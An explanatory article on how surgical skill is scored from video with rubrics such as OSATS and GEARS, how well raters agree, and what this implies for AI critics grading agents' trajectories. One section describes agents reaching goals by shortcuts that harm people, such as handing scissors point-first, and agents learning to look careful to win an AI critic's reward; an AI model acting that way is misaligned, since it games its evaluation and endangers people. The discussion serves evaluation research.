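# What automated surgical skill rating teaches about grading how AI agents perform tasks

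## How operations are scored, and why agents raise the same problem

Surgical skill rating means scoring how a surgeon operates, often from a video and against a written list of items called a rubric. The University of Toronto began using the best-known rubric in the 1990s to examine trainees. Since then, researchers have asked expert surgeons, crowds of people with no surgical training and, more recently, AI models to do the scoring. A similar practice is now developing for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as moving a robot's arms or working through a job on a computer. Developers can often check whether an agent finished its task. Some also want to grade how it did the task, and they ask another AI model to do the grading.

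The Dutch study *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak* (Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how operations are scored. In a robotic pancreatoduodenectomy, a surgeon at a console removes the head of the pancreas and part of the gut, then sews the cut bile duct to a loop of small bowel. If the join leaks, bile collects in the abdomen. The study gathered recordings of this join from 259 patients. An experienced grader watched them without knowing the surgeon, the hospital or the patient's outcome. The grader scored each join from 1 (deficient or traumatic work) to 5 (flawless work) on six items: gentleness with tissue, economy of movement, fluid handling of the instruments, smooth progress from one stage to the next, keeping the tissue in view, and overall technical skill. A second grader independently scored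 a random sample of 65. Both graders co-authored the study. Totals could run from 6 to 30, and the median was 25. The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' records, in which 18 people had a leak serious enough to need a radiological procedure or another operation.

The graders in this study scored the manner of execution, meaning how the surgeon carried out the task. The leaks were patient outcomes.

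### OSATS and GEARS

The six items are a variant of OSATS, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills. Niitsu, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2012), in *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale*, describe the original as an examination on bench models. Candidates worked through eight stations of 15 minutes each, cutting out a skin lesion at one and sewing bowel together at another. Examiners marked them with a checklist written for the particular operation and with a "global rating scale" of seven general items. The general scale is the part that spread, because it fits any operation. Le, Xi and colleagues (2017), in *Entry-Level Forward Surgical Team Training in 5th Grade Students*, a paper on fifth-year military medical students in China, print its full wording. In shortened form, the two ends of each item look like this:

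| OSATS item | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Frequent unnecessary force, or damage from misused instruments | Consistently appropriate handling with minimal damage |
| Time and motion | Many unnecessary moves | Clear economy of movement |
| Instrument handling | Repeated tentative or awkward moves | Fluid moves, no awkwardness |
| Knowledge of instruments | Often asks for the wrong instrument or uses an unsuitable one | Obviously familiar with the instruments and their names |
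| Flow of operation | Often stops and seems unsure of the next move | Obviously planned course, effortless flow between moves |
| Use of assistants | Places assistants poorly or fails to use them | Uses assistants to the best advantage throughout |
| Knowledge of the procedure | Needs specific instruction at most steps | Familiar with all aspects of the operation |

Each of the seven items is scored from 1 to 5, giving a total between 7 and 35. A score of 3 has its own description (for tissue, careful handling with occasional accidental damage), but 2 and 4 have none, so raters have to use their own judgment about when to give them. *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues, 2026) uses 314 videos of medical students suturing, each scored by three raters. When the three raters' scores are averaged, 80 percent of the item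 scores fall at points on the scale that have no description. Averaging explains part of this, since two 3s and a 4 average to 3.33.

The right-hand column of the table combines an effect on the patient (minimal tissue damage) with qualities an onlooker sees (fluid moves and effortless flow). Those qualities may well protect the patient too, but that is an assumption built into the rubric. Here, "style" means visible features of a performance, such as speed or smoothness, that raters may reward whether or not they affect the outcome. Style can also affect a score when no item names it. The usual scale for robotic surgery has no item for the time a task takes, as *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill* (2020) points out, yet many people regard time as one of the best objective signs of skill, and anyone watching a video can see whether the surgeon is quick.

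That scale is GEARS, the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills. Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues (2012), in *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills*, built it by breaking robotic operations down into basic elements in consultation with expert surgeons. It has six items:

- depth perception, or judging how far away the target is;
- bimanual dexterity, or making the two hands work together;
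- efficiency;
- force sensitivity, or pulling and pressing no harder than the tissue can take;
- autonomy, or managing without help;
- robotic control, which covers the handling of the camera and the instruments.

Most of GEARS, the scale for robotic surgery, comes from GOALS, an older scale for laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. According to the review *Intraoperative Teaching in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, GEARS added an item on robotic control and turned "tissue handling" into an item about force, because a surgeon at a console gets no sense of touch from the instruments. *External validation of Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS)* (Aghazadeh, Jayaratna and colleagues, 2015) notes that GEARS, like OSATS, has descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5. Total scores can range from 6 to 30.

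Many researchers leave out autonomy, though, so their scores range from 5 to 25. This makes sense when raters have only a video, because footage of the instruments gives little sign of how much a supervisor was prompting. Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) used this five-item form in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, with at least two blinded experts per video. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* also used it, under the name "modified GEARS". *Simulation Training in Video-Assisted and Robotic-Assisted Cardiac Surgery* gives the same name to a different version, which drops depth perception on the reasoning that a modern robot's three-dimensional view may make up for a trainee's weaker sense of depth.

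Totals from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The average in Favazza and colleagues' study was 19.9, which is about 4 per item on their five-item scale but would be 3.3 per item on the full six-item scale. OSATS totals are hard to compare for the same reason. *Advanced Simulation System for Orbitozygomatic Fracture Reconstruction*, a study of a simulator for fractures around the eye socket, used five OSATS items. *Evaluation tool for a gastroenterostomy simulated training* sets the mark for competence at 21 points out of 35, an average of 3 per item. Zwart and colleagues also divided their operations at 21 points, but out of 30, an average of 3.5 per item.

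### Steps, errors and the finished product

OSATS and GEARS are general rubrics, so the same items are used to score gallbladder and prostate operations. Tools written for a particular procedure have been studied more. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 studies of video scoring in keyhole surgery and found 31 on procedure-specific tools and 21 on general scales.

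A step-specific rubric divides one operation into parts and scores each part. *Development and Validation of an Objective Scoring Tool for Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* introduced PACE, which divides the removal of a prostate into seven domains. The suturing rubric EASE, described in AUANews' *An Assessment Tool to Provide Targeted Feedback to Robotic Surgical Trainees*, is more detailed. Its items include the needle's entry angle, the wrist rotation that drives the needle through, the spacing of the stitches and the tension of the knot.

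Other researchers count errors. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* (Gómez Ruiz, Tou and colleagues, 2022) uses a list of 129 steps and 203 possible errors for one rectal operation, with more than half of the errors classed as "critical". The rater marks each as having occurred or not. The assessment relies on the errors because a surgeon can complete every step and still make several mistakes. An error list leaves the rater much less to interpret than a phrase like "effortless flow", but it covers only the mistakes its designers thought of.

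Raters can also examine the finished product instead of watching the surgeon's hands. In most of the Dutch operations, the team laid a small gauze around the new join and checked the gauze for bile 5 to 10 minutes later. Surgeons added stitches to 96 of the 259 joins after this test. In a training lab, instructors can test whether a join holds mechanically. Some versions of OSATS, including the one in Cheng and colleagues' data, have "quality of final product" as a separate item, so the total score combines product and process.

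Product and process scores can differ. *X-AQA* (2026) puts the OSATS wording into instructions for an AI model acting as examiner. In one example, a trainee uses robotic instruments to tie two knots around a flexible tube, each of which should end up taut and secure. The printed answer gives a 2 for tissue handling, needle handling, time and motion, flow and overall performance, and a 3 for the finished knots. A good knot doesn't guarantee a good outcome for a patient. The tube exercise involves no patient, and even the gauze test comes days or weeks before anyone knows whether the patient did well.

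### Why surgeons score the process

Patients care about leaks rather than wrist rotation, but leaks are too rare to be a reliable measure of a surgeon's skill over a single year. In the Dutch data, 18 of 259 patients, about 7 percent, had serious leaks. A surgeon with that true leak rate who sews 20 such joins a year will, by chance alone, have no leaks in about one year in four. A colleague who is twice as safe will still have at least one leak in about half of all years. Comparing the two on a year's results would be little better than guessing, whereas a grader would have 20 recordings of each surgeon to assess.

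Results also come late, and Zwart and colleagues had to follow patients for up to 30 days. Results depend on the patient as well as the surgeon. For example, the width of the bile duct and a stent placed before the operation both affect the risk of complications. Niitsu and colleagues observe that blood loss and operating time, which surgeons traditionally used to gauge skill, also vary with the patient's condition. Researchers can correct for such differences statistically, a method called risk adjustment, but only if someone recorded them.

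A rubric also helps with teaching, because it gives a supervisor something specific to discuss. Hearing that a patient's join leaked doesn't tell a trainee which stitch to place differently. In the Hiroshima hospital where Niitsu and colleagues worked, supervisors scored trainees after each operation, sometimes with a debriefing, and went over the changes in scores with them every six months. *Doing well* found limited technical feedback in supervisors' assessments and sorted their written comments by OSATS item. One comment that did have technical content, filed under respect for tissue, was specific enough for a trainee to act on the next morning. It said that excessive force had made holes in a flap of peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen.

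These are good reasons to score the process, but they don't show that the scores are right. A surgeon's leak rate over 20 operations is a poor measure of skill, but a leak is bad in itself. A low mark for awkward movement matters only if the awkwardness leads to harm or is a sign of something else that does.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers who test a rubric usually begin with its reliability, or consistency. The most common kind is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters give the same performance the same score. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues calculated it as the number of judgments on which two assessors agreed, divided by all the judgments they made. Their assessors had to reach 0.8 on practice videos before they could score the real ones. If two trained assessors cannot agree, a score depends mostly on who gave it, and Gómez Ruiz and colleagues cite testing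 guidelines under which an unreliable assessment is automatically invalid. A reliable assessment can still be invalid, because two graders who both favor brisk, smooth operating could agree on every video and both be wrong about which patients will develop a leak.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular use of a score, so testing OSATS once can't validate it for every use, although much of the surgical literature speaks of a "validated tool". In the Hiroshima program, the supervisors knew how many years of training each surgeon had, and may have marked senior trainees higher for that reason. Niitsu and colleagues concede that this could be critical in an examination for a certificate, but they think it hardly matters for feedback, even though the rubric, raters and scores are the same. Predicting which patients will have complications would need different evidence again,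 because a score can track a trainee's progress accurately and still be unrelated to complications among fully trained surgeons.

Grüter and colleagues sort the evidence for validity into five kinds: whether a rubric's items cover the skill, how raters arrive at their answers, whether raters and items agree with one another, whether scores are related to anything outside the rubric (experience, another rubric, clinical outcomes), and what follows from using the scores, including any pass mark. Each kind earns 0 to 3 points, and the review describes a total of 11 or more as substantial validity. Readers should be a little wary of this total, because a tool could collect 12 points from four of the kinds and count as substantially valid without any evidence that its scores are related to experience or patient outcomes. That evidence matters most to someone who wants to know whether a high score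 means a safer operation.

### The same problem with agents

An agent leaves a record of its work, much like a surgical video. Researchers call this record a trajectory. It contains every step the agent took on a task, in order, such as a robot's movements or the commands a software agent typed and the results it got back. As with surgery, someone has to decide what in the record deserves credit.

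AI agents are often scored on how much of a task they complete. In *FLORA* (2026), a set of AI models for robotics research, one model uses views from several cameras to score a robot against a rubric. The rubric lists the steps of the task in order, with a maximum score for each and two to five levels for partial completion. It resembles a surgical step rubric, but its levels describe only how far the robot got, not how well it moved. If the step is to put a slice of bread on a plate, a robot that squashes the bread on the way could earn full marks.

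*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which an agent reaches its goal in an undesirable way. In the plainest example, a robot hands a person a pair of scissors with the points toward them. The person gets the scissors, so a check on the goal finds nothing wrong. In another, a robot forces open a cabinet door and may damage the hinge, although nothing shows at the time. Guan and colleagues trace the problem to instructions, which never spell out everything that people care about. An agent that learns only from reaching the goal has an incentive to take any shortcut the instruction doesn't rule out.

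Their proposal is to have a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images or video along with text and answers in text, watch the robot and object to what it does badly. They call such a model a "behavior critic" and tried the idea on a collection of household videos. The broader term AI critic covers any AI model that comments on or scores another agent's performance, whether on video or in a written log. (Guan and colleagues use "style" for common human preferences that an agent can violate without failing at the task. In the narrower sense used here, scissors held out point first are not a matter of style, because they can hurt someone.)

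The reasons for judging the process in surgery apply almost unchanged to agents. Most people who are offered scissors point first will take them unharmed, so a developer may wait a long time for an injury, and whether one happens depends partly on the person reaching out. The hinge may not give way until months later, and a developer who learns that it broke still has to find out what the robot should have done differently.

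Scoring how a task is performed also carries a similar risk in both fields. An AI critic may reward an agent for looking careful, much as a surgical grader may reward smooth hand movements, and an agent in training will do more of whatever is rewarded. Surgical researchers have had three decades to find out how useful such scores are, and they have hospital records to check them against. The question in both fields is when people can trust these scores, and for which uses.

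## Do raters agree with one another?

Two experts can watch the same operation and give it different scores. How serious the disagreement looks depends partly on the statistic, because the same two raters' agreement can seem excellent by one measure and poor by another.

### Correlation and agreement

Suppose one surgeon scores three videos at 10, 15 and 20, and another scores the same videos at 15, 20 and 25. The correlation between their scores is a perfect 1, because correlation measures only whether the two sets rise and fall together. But the second surgeon scored every video 5 points higher, so with a pass mark of 15, the trainee in the first video would fail with one surgeon and pass with the other.

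Many surgical researchers have reported correlations as if they measured agreement. In *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill*, Groenier, Brummer and colleagues collected 491 reliability figures from 247 papers published up to 2016. About half of the 420 figures they examined closely were correlations or similar statistics, which they consider inappropriate for the purpose. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, for example, two raters scored ten practice videos with OSATS, the general rubric for surgical skill. Their totals had a rank correlation of 0.954, but one rater's totals were on average 2.1 points higher than the other's.

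The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, can take such gaps into account. It divides the variation in scores into differences between the performances (P), differences in how strict the raters are (R), and everything else, such as a lapse of attention (E). For a single rater,

ICC = P / (P + R + E)

An ICC of 1 means that all the variation comes from the performances, and 0 means that none of it does. For the two surgeons above, the ICC is 0.67. A second version, the "consistency" ICC, leaves out R and would be 1 for them. Researchers don't always report which version they used.

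The ICC also depends on how much the people being rated differ from one another. Suppose R and E add up to 4. If the trainees differ widely, with P at 16, the ICC is 0.80. If the same raters score a group of more similar surgeons, with P at 4, the ICC falls to 0.50, even though the raters disagree as much as before. A high ICC from a study that mixed students with experts is therefore weak evidence that raters can tell one practicing surgeon from another.

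### Correcting for chance

Some rating tools allow only two answers. In *Development and preliminary validation*, Nikolian, Camacho and colleagues had six surgeons assess hernia repairs with a rubric that allows only "safe" or "unsafe". The simplest measure of agreement for such ratings is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but it can be very misleading when one answer is rare.

Imagine two raters who judge 200 operations. Each calls 190 of them (95 percent) safe and flags 10 as unsafe. They agree on 182, or 91 percent. But two people who each flagged 10 operations at random, without watching any of them, would agree on 90.5 percent on average: 0.95 × 0.95 for the cases both call safe, plus 0.05 × 0.05 for the cases both call unsafe. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that:

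kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, even though the two raters agreed 91 percent of the time. It is low because the second rater flagged only one of the 10 operations that the first rater flagged. If they had agreed on five of the 10, the percentage would have risen only from 91 to 95, while kappa would have risen to 0.47.

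*Self-directed learning by video as a means to improve technical skills*, a randomized trial with surgery residents, describes a real case nearly as bad. Two attending surgeons independently watched each resident's filmed anastomosis (a sewn join) and agreed on whether to pass it 68 percent of the time. Chance would have given 64 percent, so kappa was only 0.105, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.41. Yet their total OSATS scores had a correlation of 0.58. The surgeons seem to have ranked the residents in roughly similar order while disagreeing about which ones were good enough to pass.

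Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed part compares scores that different raters gave to the same performance, while the expected part compares scores drawn at random from all the scores. On a five-point scale, researchers often square the distance between scores, so a disagreement between a 2 and a 5 counts nine times as much as one between a 2 and a 3. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits studies where each member of a large group rates only a few videos. In the 200-operation example, alpha is 0.055 and kappa is 0.053.

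### Averaging over many raters

Averaging cancels out some of the errors of individual raters. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, the average score from ten raters has a reliability of 4 / 4.6, or 0.87. If a single rater's reliability is only 0.25, the average from thirty raters has a reliability of 7.5 / 8.25, or 0.91. That average looks very reliable, even though three-quarters of the variation in each person's scores has nothing to do with differences between the performances.

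The 0.91 is the right figure if thirty people will rate every surgeon. A hospital that reads it in a paper and gives the form to one supervisor would be misled, because the right figure for one rater is 0.25. A reader who knows how many raters went into an average can use the formula in reverse to find the reliability of a single rater. In *Video-based assessment (VBA) of an open, simulated orthopedic surgical procedure* (Al-Hubaishi, Hillier and colleagues, 2023), five surgeons scored videos of four residents repairing forearm fractures on cadavers, and their average rating had a "good" ICC of 0.832. One of those surgeons alone would have had a reliability of about 0.50. With only four residents, even the 0.832 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.247 to 0.988. Sometimes no figure is available. *Evaluating the evaluators* reports that C-SATS, a company that provides ratings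 by trained non-experts, was unable to disclose its inter-rater reliability data.

The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. A preference that all thirty share, such as a liking for fast hands, doesn't average out. The ICC counts it as part of P, the differences between performances, because the raters agree on it. Adding raters with the same preference doesn't remove it, and neither does running a single AI model repeatedly.

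### How well surgical raters agree

Groenier and colleagues estimated a pooled kappa of 0.78 and raw agreement of 84 percent. But only 14 of their 247 papers reported enough detail to be included, and among those 14, checklists outnumbered rating scales two to one. The pooled kappa is therefore a poor guide to agreement on OSATS or on GEARS, the general rating scale for robotic surgery. For high-stakes decisions, such as whether a trainee may progress, Groenier and colleagues want a reliability of at least 0.90 from a statistic that measures agreement. Only 14 percent of the published figures met both conditions. In 62 percent of the papers, the people being rated were working in a simulated setting.

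Kramp, van Det and colleagues (2015) found decent agreement on OSATS in a study with real patients. In *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment*, they asked seven surgeons and three senior trainees to score videos of three gallbladder removals. The single-rater ICC was 0.78 for OSATS, 0.74 for GOALS (the general scale for keyhole surgery) and 0.84 for a new rubric that lists the steps of the operation and records how much help the trainee needed with each. The three operators had done 3, 9 and 27 such operations, so they were easy to tell apart, which raises the ICC. Even so, the middle trainee's OSATS totals, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 39 to 86.

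Agreement also varied a lot between items. Among the OSATS and GOALS items, the surgically trained raters agreed most on efficiency, which is part of GOALS, with an ICC of 0.87. The ICC was only 0.47 for "respect for tissue" in OSATS and 0.49 for "tissue handling" in GOALS. Three videos are too few to settle the matter, but it is worrying that the raters agreed less on how tissue was handled, which is closer to what could hurt a patient, than on efficiency, which is easy to see.

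Jogerst, Eurboonyanun and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of the ACS/APDS Resident Skills Curriculum*, found much lower agreement between raters using OSATS. Three raters, one in person and two watching video, scored 24 performances of hand-sewn bowel and blood vessel joins. ICCs ranged from 0.12 to 0.75, and differences between raters accounted for up to 32 percent of the variation in scores. Video ratings were more consistent than in-person ratings.

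The table converts averaged ICCs to estimates for one rater to make studies with different numbers of raters easier to compare. It also includes three other sources. *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm* had four surgeons rate a single action, placing a clip, 949 times. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, a surgeon and a resident each judged whether the operator had exposed the anatomy properly during a gallbladder removal. *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* tested a simulator for a step in breast reconstruction.

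| Source | Tool | Setting | Reported ICC | Estimate for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramp and colleagues | OSATS | Patients | 0.78, one rater | 0.78 |
| Kramp and colleagues | Steps and help needed | Patients | 0.84, one rater | 0.84 |
| *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm* | Clip placement, 1 to 5 | Patients | 0.79, one rater | 0.79 |
| *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* | Exposure of the anatomy | Patients | 0.63, average of two | 0.46 |
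| Al-Hubaishi and colleagues | General scale for readiness to operate | Cadavers | 0.83, average of five | 0.50 |
| *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* | OSATS | Simulator | 0.82, average of two | 0.69 |
| *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* | Task checklist | Simulator | 0.58, average of two | 0.40 |

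Raters using GEARS agreed poorly in several studies. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues found that two trained assessors of rectal operations agreed on 49 percent of their GEARS scores, compared with 94 percent of their yes-or-no judgments about steps and errors. *Objective assessment of intraoperative skills for robot-assisted partial nephrectomy (RAPN)*, a study of operations that remove part of a kidney, reports a mean reliability of 0.44 for GEARS. *Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery* (2019), a trial of a skills course, reports reliabilities of 0.40 to 0.67 for GEARS and 0.82 to 0.97 for the trial's checklists.

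The yes-or-no error list is probably more reliable than GEARS, but by less than the gap between 94 and 49 percent suggests, because neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Surgeons in that study made roughly 25 of the 203 listed errors per operation. Two assessors who each ticked 25 errors at random would agree on about 78 percent of the list, because both would leave most errors unticked. By that rough estimate, 94 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7. On GEARS, raters who used all five points equally would match by chance only 20 percent of the time.

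Step-specific tools are often more reliable than general scales, but not always. On the breast reconstruction simulator, the checklist was clearly less reliable than OSATS. *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports ICCs from 0.446 to 0.829 across 27 items, and the two lowest were both OSATS items about knowledge. The videos in Kramp and colleagues' study may also have raised agreement on their step rubric. They had subtitles of the supervisor's remarks and showed when the supervisor took over, so raters could partly copy the supervisor's view of how much help the trainee needed. Kramp and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because scrub nurses, who might have relied on such cues most, were about equally consistent with all three tools.

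None of these studies directly compares a simulator with the operating room. For GEARS, the agreement figures from the skills course and from real operations overlap, and the best single-rater figures in the table come from operations on patients. Agreement may depend more on what the raters had to judge than on where the operation took place.

### Strict raters, generous raters and first impressions

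Some raters are strict (severity) and others generous (leniency). In the gallbladder study with 27 items, one reviewer gave an average OSATS score of 3.75 and another gave 4.26, a gap of about half a point on a five-point scale. Their scores on the step-specific part did not differ significantly. Severity also explains some of the disagreement in Kramp and colleagues' study. For the OSATS item on the use of assistants, the ICC among surgically trained raters was 0.58 when differences in strictness counted as disagreement and 0.74 when they didn't.

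A strict rater does little harm to a ranking if the same people rate everyone, but when different supervisors rate different trainees, whether a trainee passes can depend on which supervisor they happen to get.

Other raters avoid the ends of the scale and give nearly everyone a 3. This habit, called central tendency, causes range compression, in which scores bunch in a narrow band and barely separate good work from bad. Kramp and colleagues tried to prevent it by encouraging their raters to use the full scale.

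The halo effect is harder to spot. A rater forms one overall impression and lets it influence the score on every item, so a trainee who looks confident also scores well for gentleness. Kramp and colleagues excluded a rater who had given every item the same score on four of nine forms. In the robotic suturing study, one rater's OSATS totals correlated at 0.994 with their totals on a modified GEARS. The two scales measure similar skills, but a correlation that high suggests that the rater was recording the same overall judgment on both.

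The halo effect can make a rubric look better than it is. When a rater scores every item from one overall impression, the item scores will agree closely, and researchers may take this as a sign of a well-built scale. If several raters share the impression, perhaps because the trainee moves quickly, agreement between raters also rises.

Kramp and colleagues discuss an alternative view, that raters differ because they notice different things, and each may be right about what they saw. The raters in their study disagreed most about the hardest step, freeing the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, where there is more than one thing to judge. On this view, an examiner should use several raters to get a fuller picture of the performance, rather than a more reliable score. That makes sense for feedback, but a certifying board still has to pass or fail the trainee, who will want to know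 that another panel would have made the same decision.

### Training, video examples and more cases

There is only weak evidence that training raters of surgical skill makes them agree more. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, found four controlled studies of training for raters of technical skill, and none showed a benefit. Two used the same 47 surgeons, some of whom watched a video that defined each level of performance. This method, called frame-of-reference training, has the best record in other fields. The trained surgeons agreed somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another study, eight surgeons judged knot tying after some had learned about common rating errors. Reliability was 0.71 in the trained group and 0.80 in the untrained group.

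These studies were small and tested brief training, often on simple tasks, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Training has sometimes worked elsewhere in medicine. Doctors agreed more closely after a four-day workshop on judging trainees' encounters with patients, and the improvement lasted eight months. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, on a rubric for teaching skill, reports a rise in the ICC from 0.04 to 0.64, though raters who start near zero have plenty of room to improve. Training can also shift raters' scores without making them more accurate. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a study in which doctors attended a 90-minute session before scoring students' physical examinations. They became stricter than untrained colleagues but came no closer to an expert panel's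 scores.

Another approach is to build the training into the rating form. Patnaik, Anton and Stefanidis, in *A video anchored rating scale leads to high inter-rater reliability*, added short clips of poor, average and excellent work to a suturing rubric. With no other training, eleven raters, from students to attending surgeons, scored 15 videos of suturing on live pigs. The average correlation between two raters was 0.80, and the ICC for the average of all eleven was 0.98. The second figure follows from the first, since the Spearman-Brown formula converts 0.80 for one rater into 0.98 for the average of eleven.

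An earlier study that used the same rubric without the clips found an ICC of 0.68 between novices and experts. The improvement is promising but uncertain, as Patnaik and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody compared the two versions directly. They also chose the 15 videos to cover the whole range from very poor to very good suturing, which makes agreement easier. The raters' scores did correlate with an objective score based on time, accuracy and knot security, at 0.84 for experts and 0.69 for novices. But part of that objective score is speed, which raters could see for themselves.

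All these methods are meant to improve the score for one video. But a surgeon's performance also varies between operations, depending on the patient's anatomy and how the surgeon is doing that day, and adding raters for the same video can't average out that variation. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between surgeons, 20 percent from differences between one surgeon's operations, and 40 percent from independent rater error. Ten ratings of one video would measure the surgeon's usual skill with a reliability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.04), or about 0.63. Ten ratings spread over five operations, two for each, would raise the reliability to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.83. With a single video, reliability could not exceed about 0.67, however many raters scored it.

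In Grüter and colleagues' review, 12 studies compared scores with patient outcomes, and six of them judged each surgeon on a single recording. Those six studies can't separate how well a surgeon usually operates from how well one operation went.

### Surgeons' ratings of themselves

Surgeons could save their peers time by scoring their own videos, if they judged their own work well. *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 25 surgeons in Michigan who perform weight-loss operations. Each volunteered a video of a typical sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach. The surgeons rated their own videos, and their peers also rated them, from 1 ("surgeon-in-training") to 5 ("master surgeon"). Self-ratings ranged from 2.5 to 5.

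Varban and colleagues divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peer rating and compared the six surgeons with the highest ratios to the six with the lowest. On average, the high-ratio surgeons rated themselves 58 percent higher than their peers rated them. Their mean peer rating was 2.98, so their self-ratings must have averaged around 4.7. The low-ratio surgeons had a mean peer rating of 3.79 and rated themselves slightly lower than that. The weaker group therefore rated its own work higher than the better group did, although the two had similar experience.

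The researchers then compared the two groups' complications within 30 days, adjusting for differences between patients. Complication rates were similar after 24,186 sleeve gastrectomies, the operation in the videos. But after gastric bypass, a more complex operation with 12,888 cases in the registry, surgeons who over-rated themselves had leaks in 0.65 percent of patients, compared with 0.27 percent for the other group.

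Varban and colleagues suggest that video ratings could identify surgeons with poor self-awareness who might benefit from coaching. The leak result supports this only weakly, because each group had six surgeons and leaks were one of eight outcomes the study tracked. If the researchers compared all eight for both operations, and the results were independent, chance would produce at least one difference this striking about a quarter of the time. The ratio is also hard to interpret, because either a high self-rating or a low peer rating raises it. Peers gave the six over-raters lower marks, so the extra leaks may reflect weaker technique and have little to do with self-awareness.

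## Do scores separate novices from experts?

Raters can agree closely without judging skill. To find out whether a rubric measures skill, researchers usually score people whose experience they know and check whether the more experienced score higher. This is called a known-groups comparison, and surgical papers tend to report a positive result as "construct validity". Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, report that 73 percent of studies of simulation-based assessment used this comparison.

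### The first tests of OSATS and GEARS

*Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997) reports an early test of OSATS, the general rubric for surgical skill. Twenty residents took the examination twice, once on bench models and once on live animals. Examiners scored them with a checklist for each operation and with the general rating scale. In both versions, the general ratings differed between levels of training, but the checklist scores did not. The paper concludes that general ratings are the better method.

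That conclusion assumes that the method that follows seniority more closely is the better measure of skill. This may be true, but a general scale also gives examiners more freedom to reward the confident manner that comes with seniority. The samples were also small. In *Testing technical skill via an innovative "bench station" examination*, Reznick, Regehr and colleagues (1997) tested 48 residents in what they called a large-scale version.

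Goh and colleagues tested GEARS, the scale for robotic surgery, on 25 trainees and four attending (fully qualified) surgeons during prostate removals. The attending surgeons scored higher than fourth- and fifth-year residents, but the study found no difference between them and sixth-year residents. With only four attending surgeons, it could easily have missed one. Some raters also knew whom they were rating, because the operators scored themselves and an attending surgeon also scored them.

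Aghazadeh and colleagues had two expert raters, who did not know the operators' identities, use GEARS to score them on sewing a section of a live pig's bowel to the lining of the abdomen. The nine experts, who had done a median of 350 robotic operations, all scored between 29 and 30 out of 30, and nobody else scored above 27. Nearly all the experts had full marks, so GEARS couldn't have ranked them on this task. The 24 novices, most of whom had never led a robotic operation, had a median score of 19. The 14 people with 5 to 30 operations had a median of 20.75, and the difference between these two groups just missed statistical significance.

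### Scoring by crowds

Expert surgeons have little time to watch videos. In crowd-sourced assessment, many people with no surgical training score short clips online instead, and researchers average their scores, hoping that individual errors cancel out.

*Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings of videos of 12 surgeons using a robot to sew up the bladders of live pigs. The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers per video at 75 cents each. Workers had to pick the better of two surgeons in a pair of sample videos and pass an attention check, and 487 of the 600 did both. Those workers and seven experienced robotic surgeons scored the videos on the same five GEARS items. The crowd took under five hours and the surgeons took 14 days. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.95.

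The crowd was much more generous, though, by an average of 3.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25. The performance that the surgeons scored lowest got 9.0 from them and 15.5 from the crowd. Holst and colleagues also concede that their surgeons ranged from novices to robotic faculty, so that laypeople may have found the differences easy to see. The published averages support this. Among the seven performances that the surgeons rated highest, the correlation between the two sets of scores drops to about 0.68. (Three of the researchers later held shares in C-SATS, the company formed to sell the method, but they had collected the data before it existed.)

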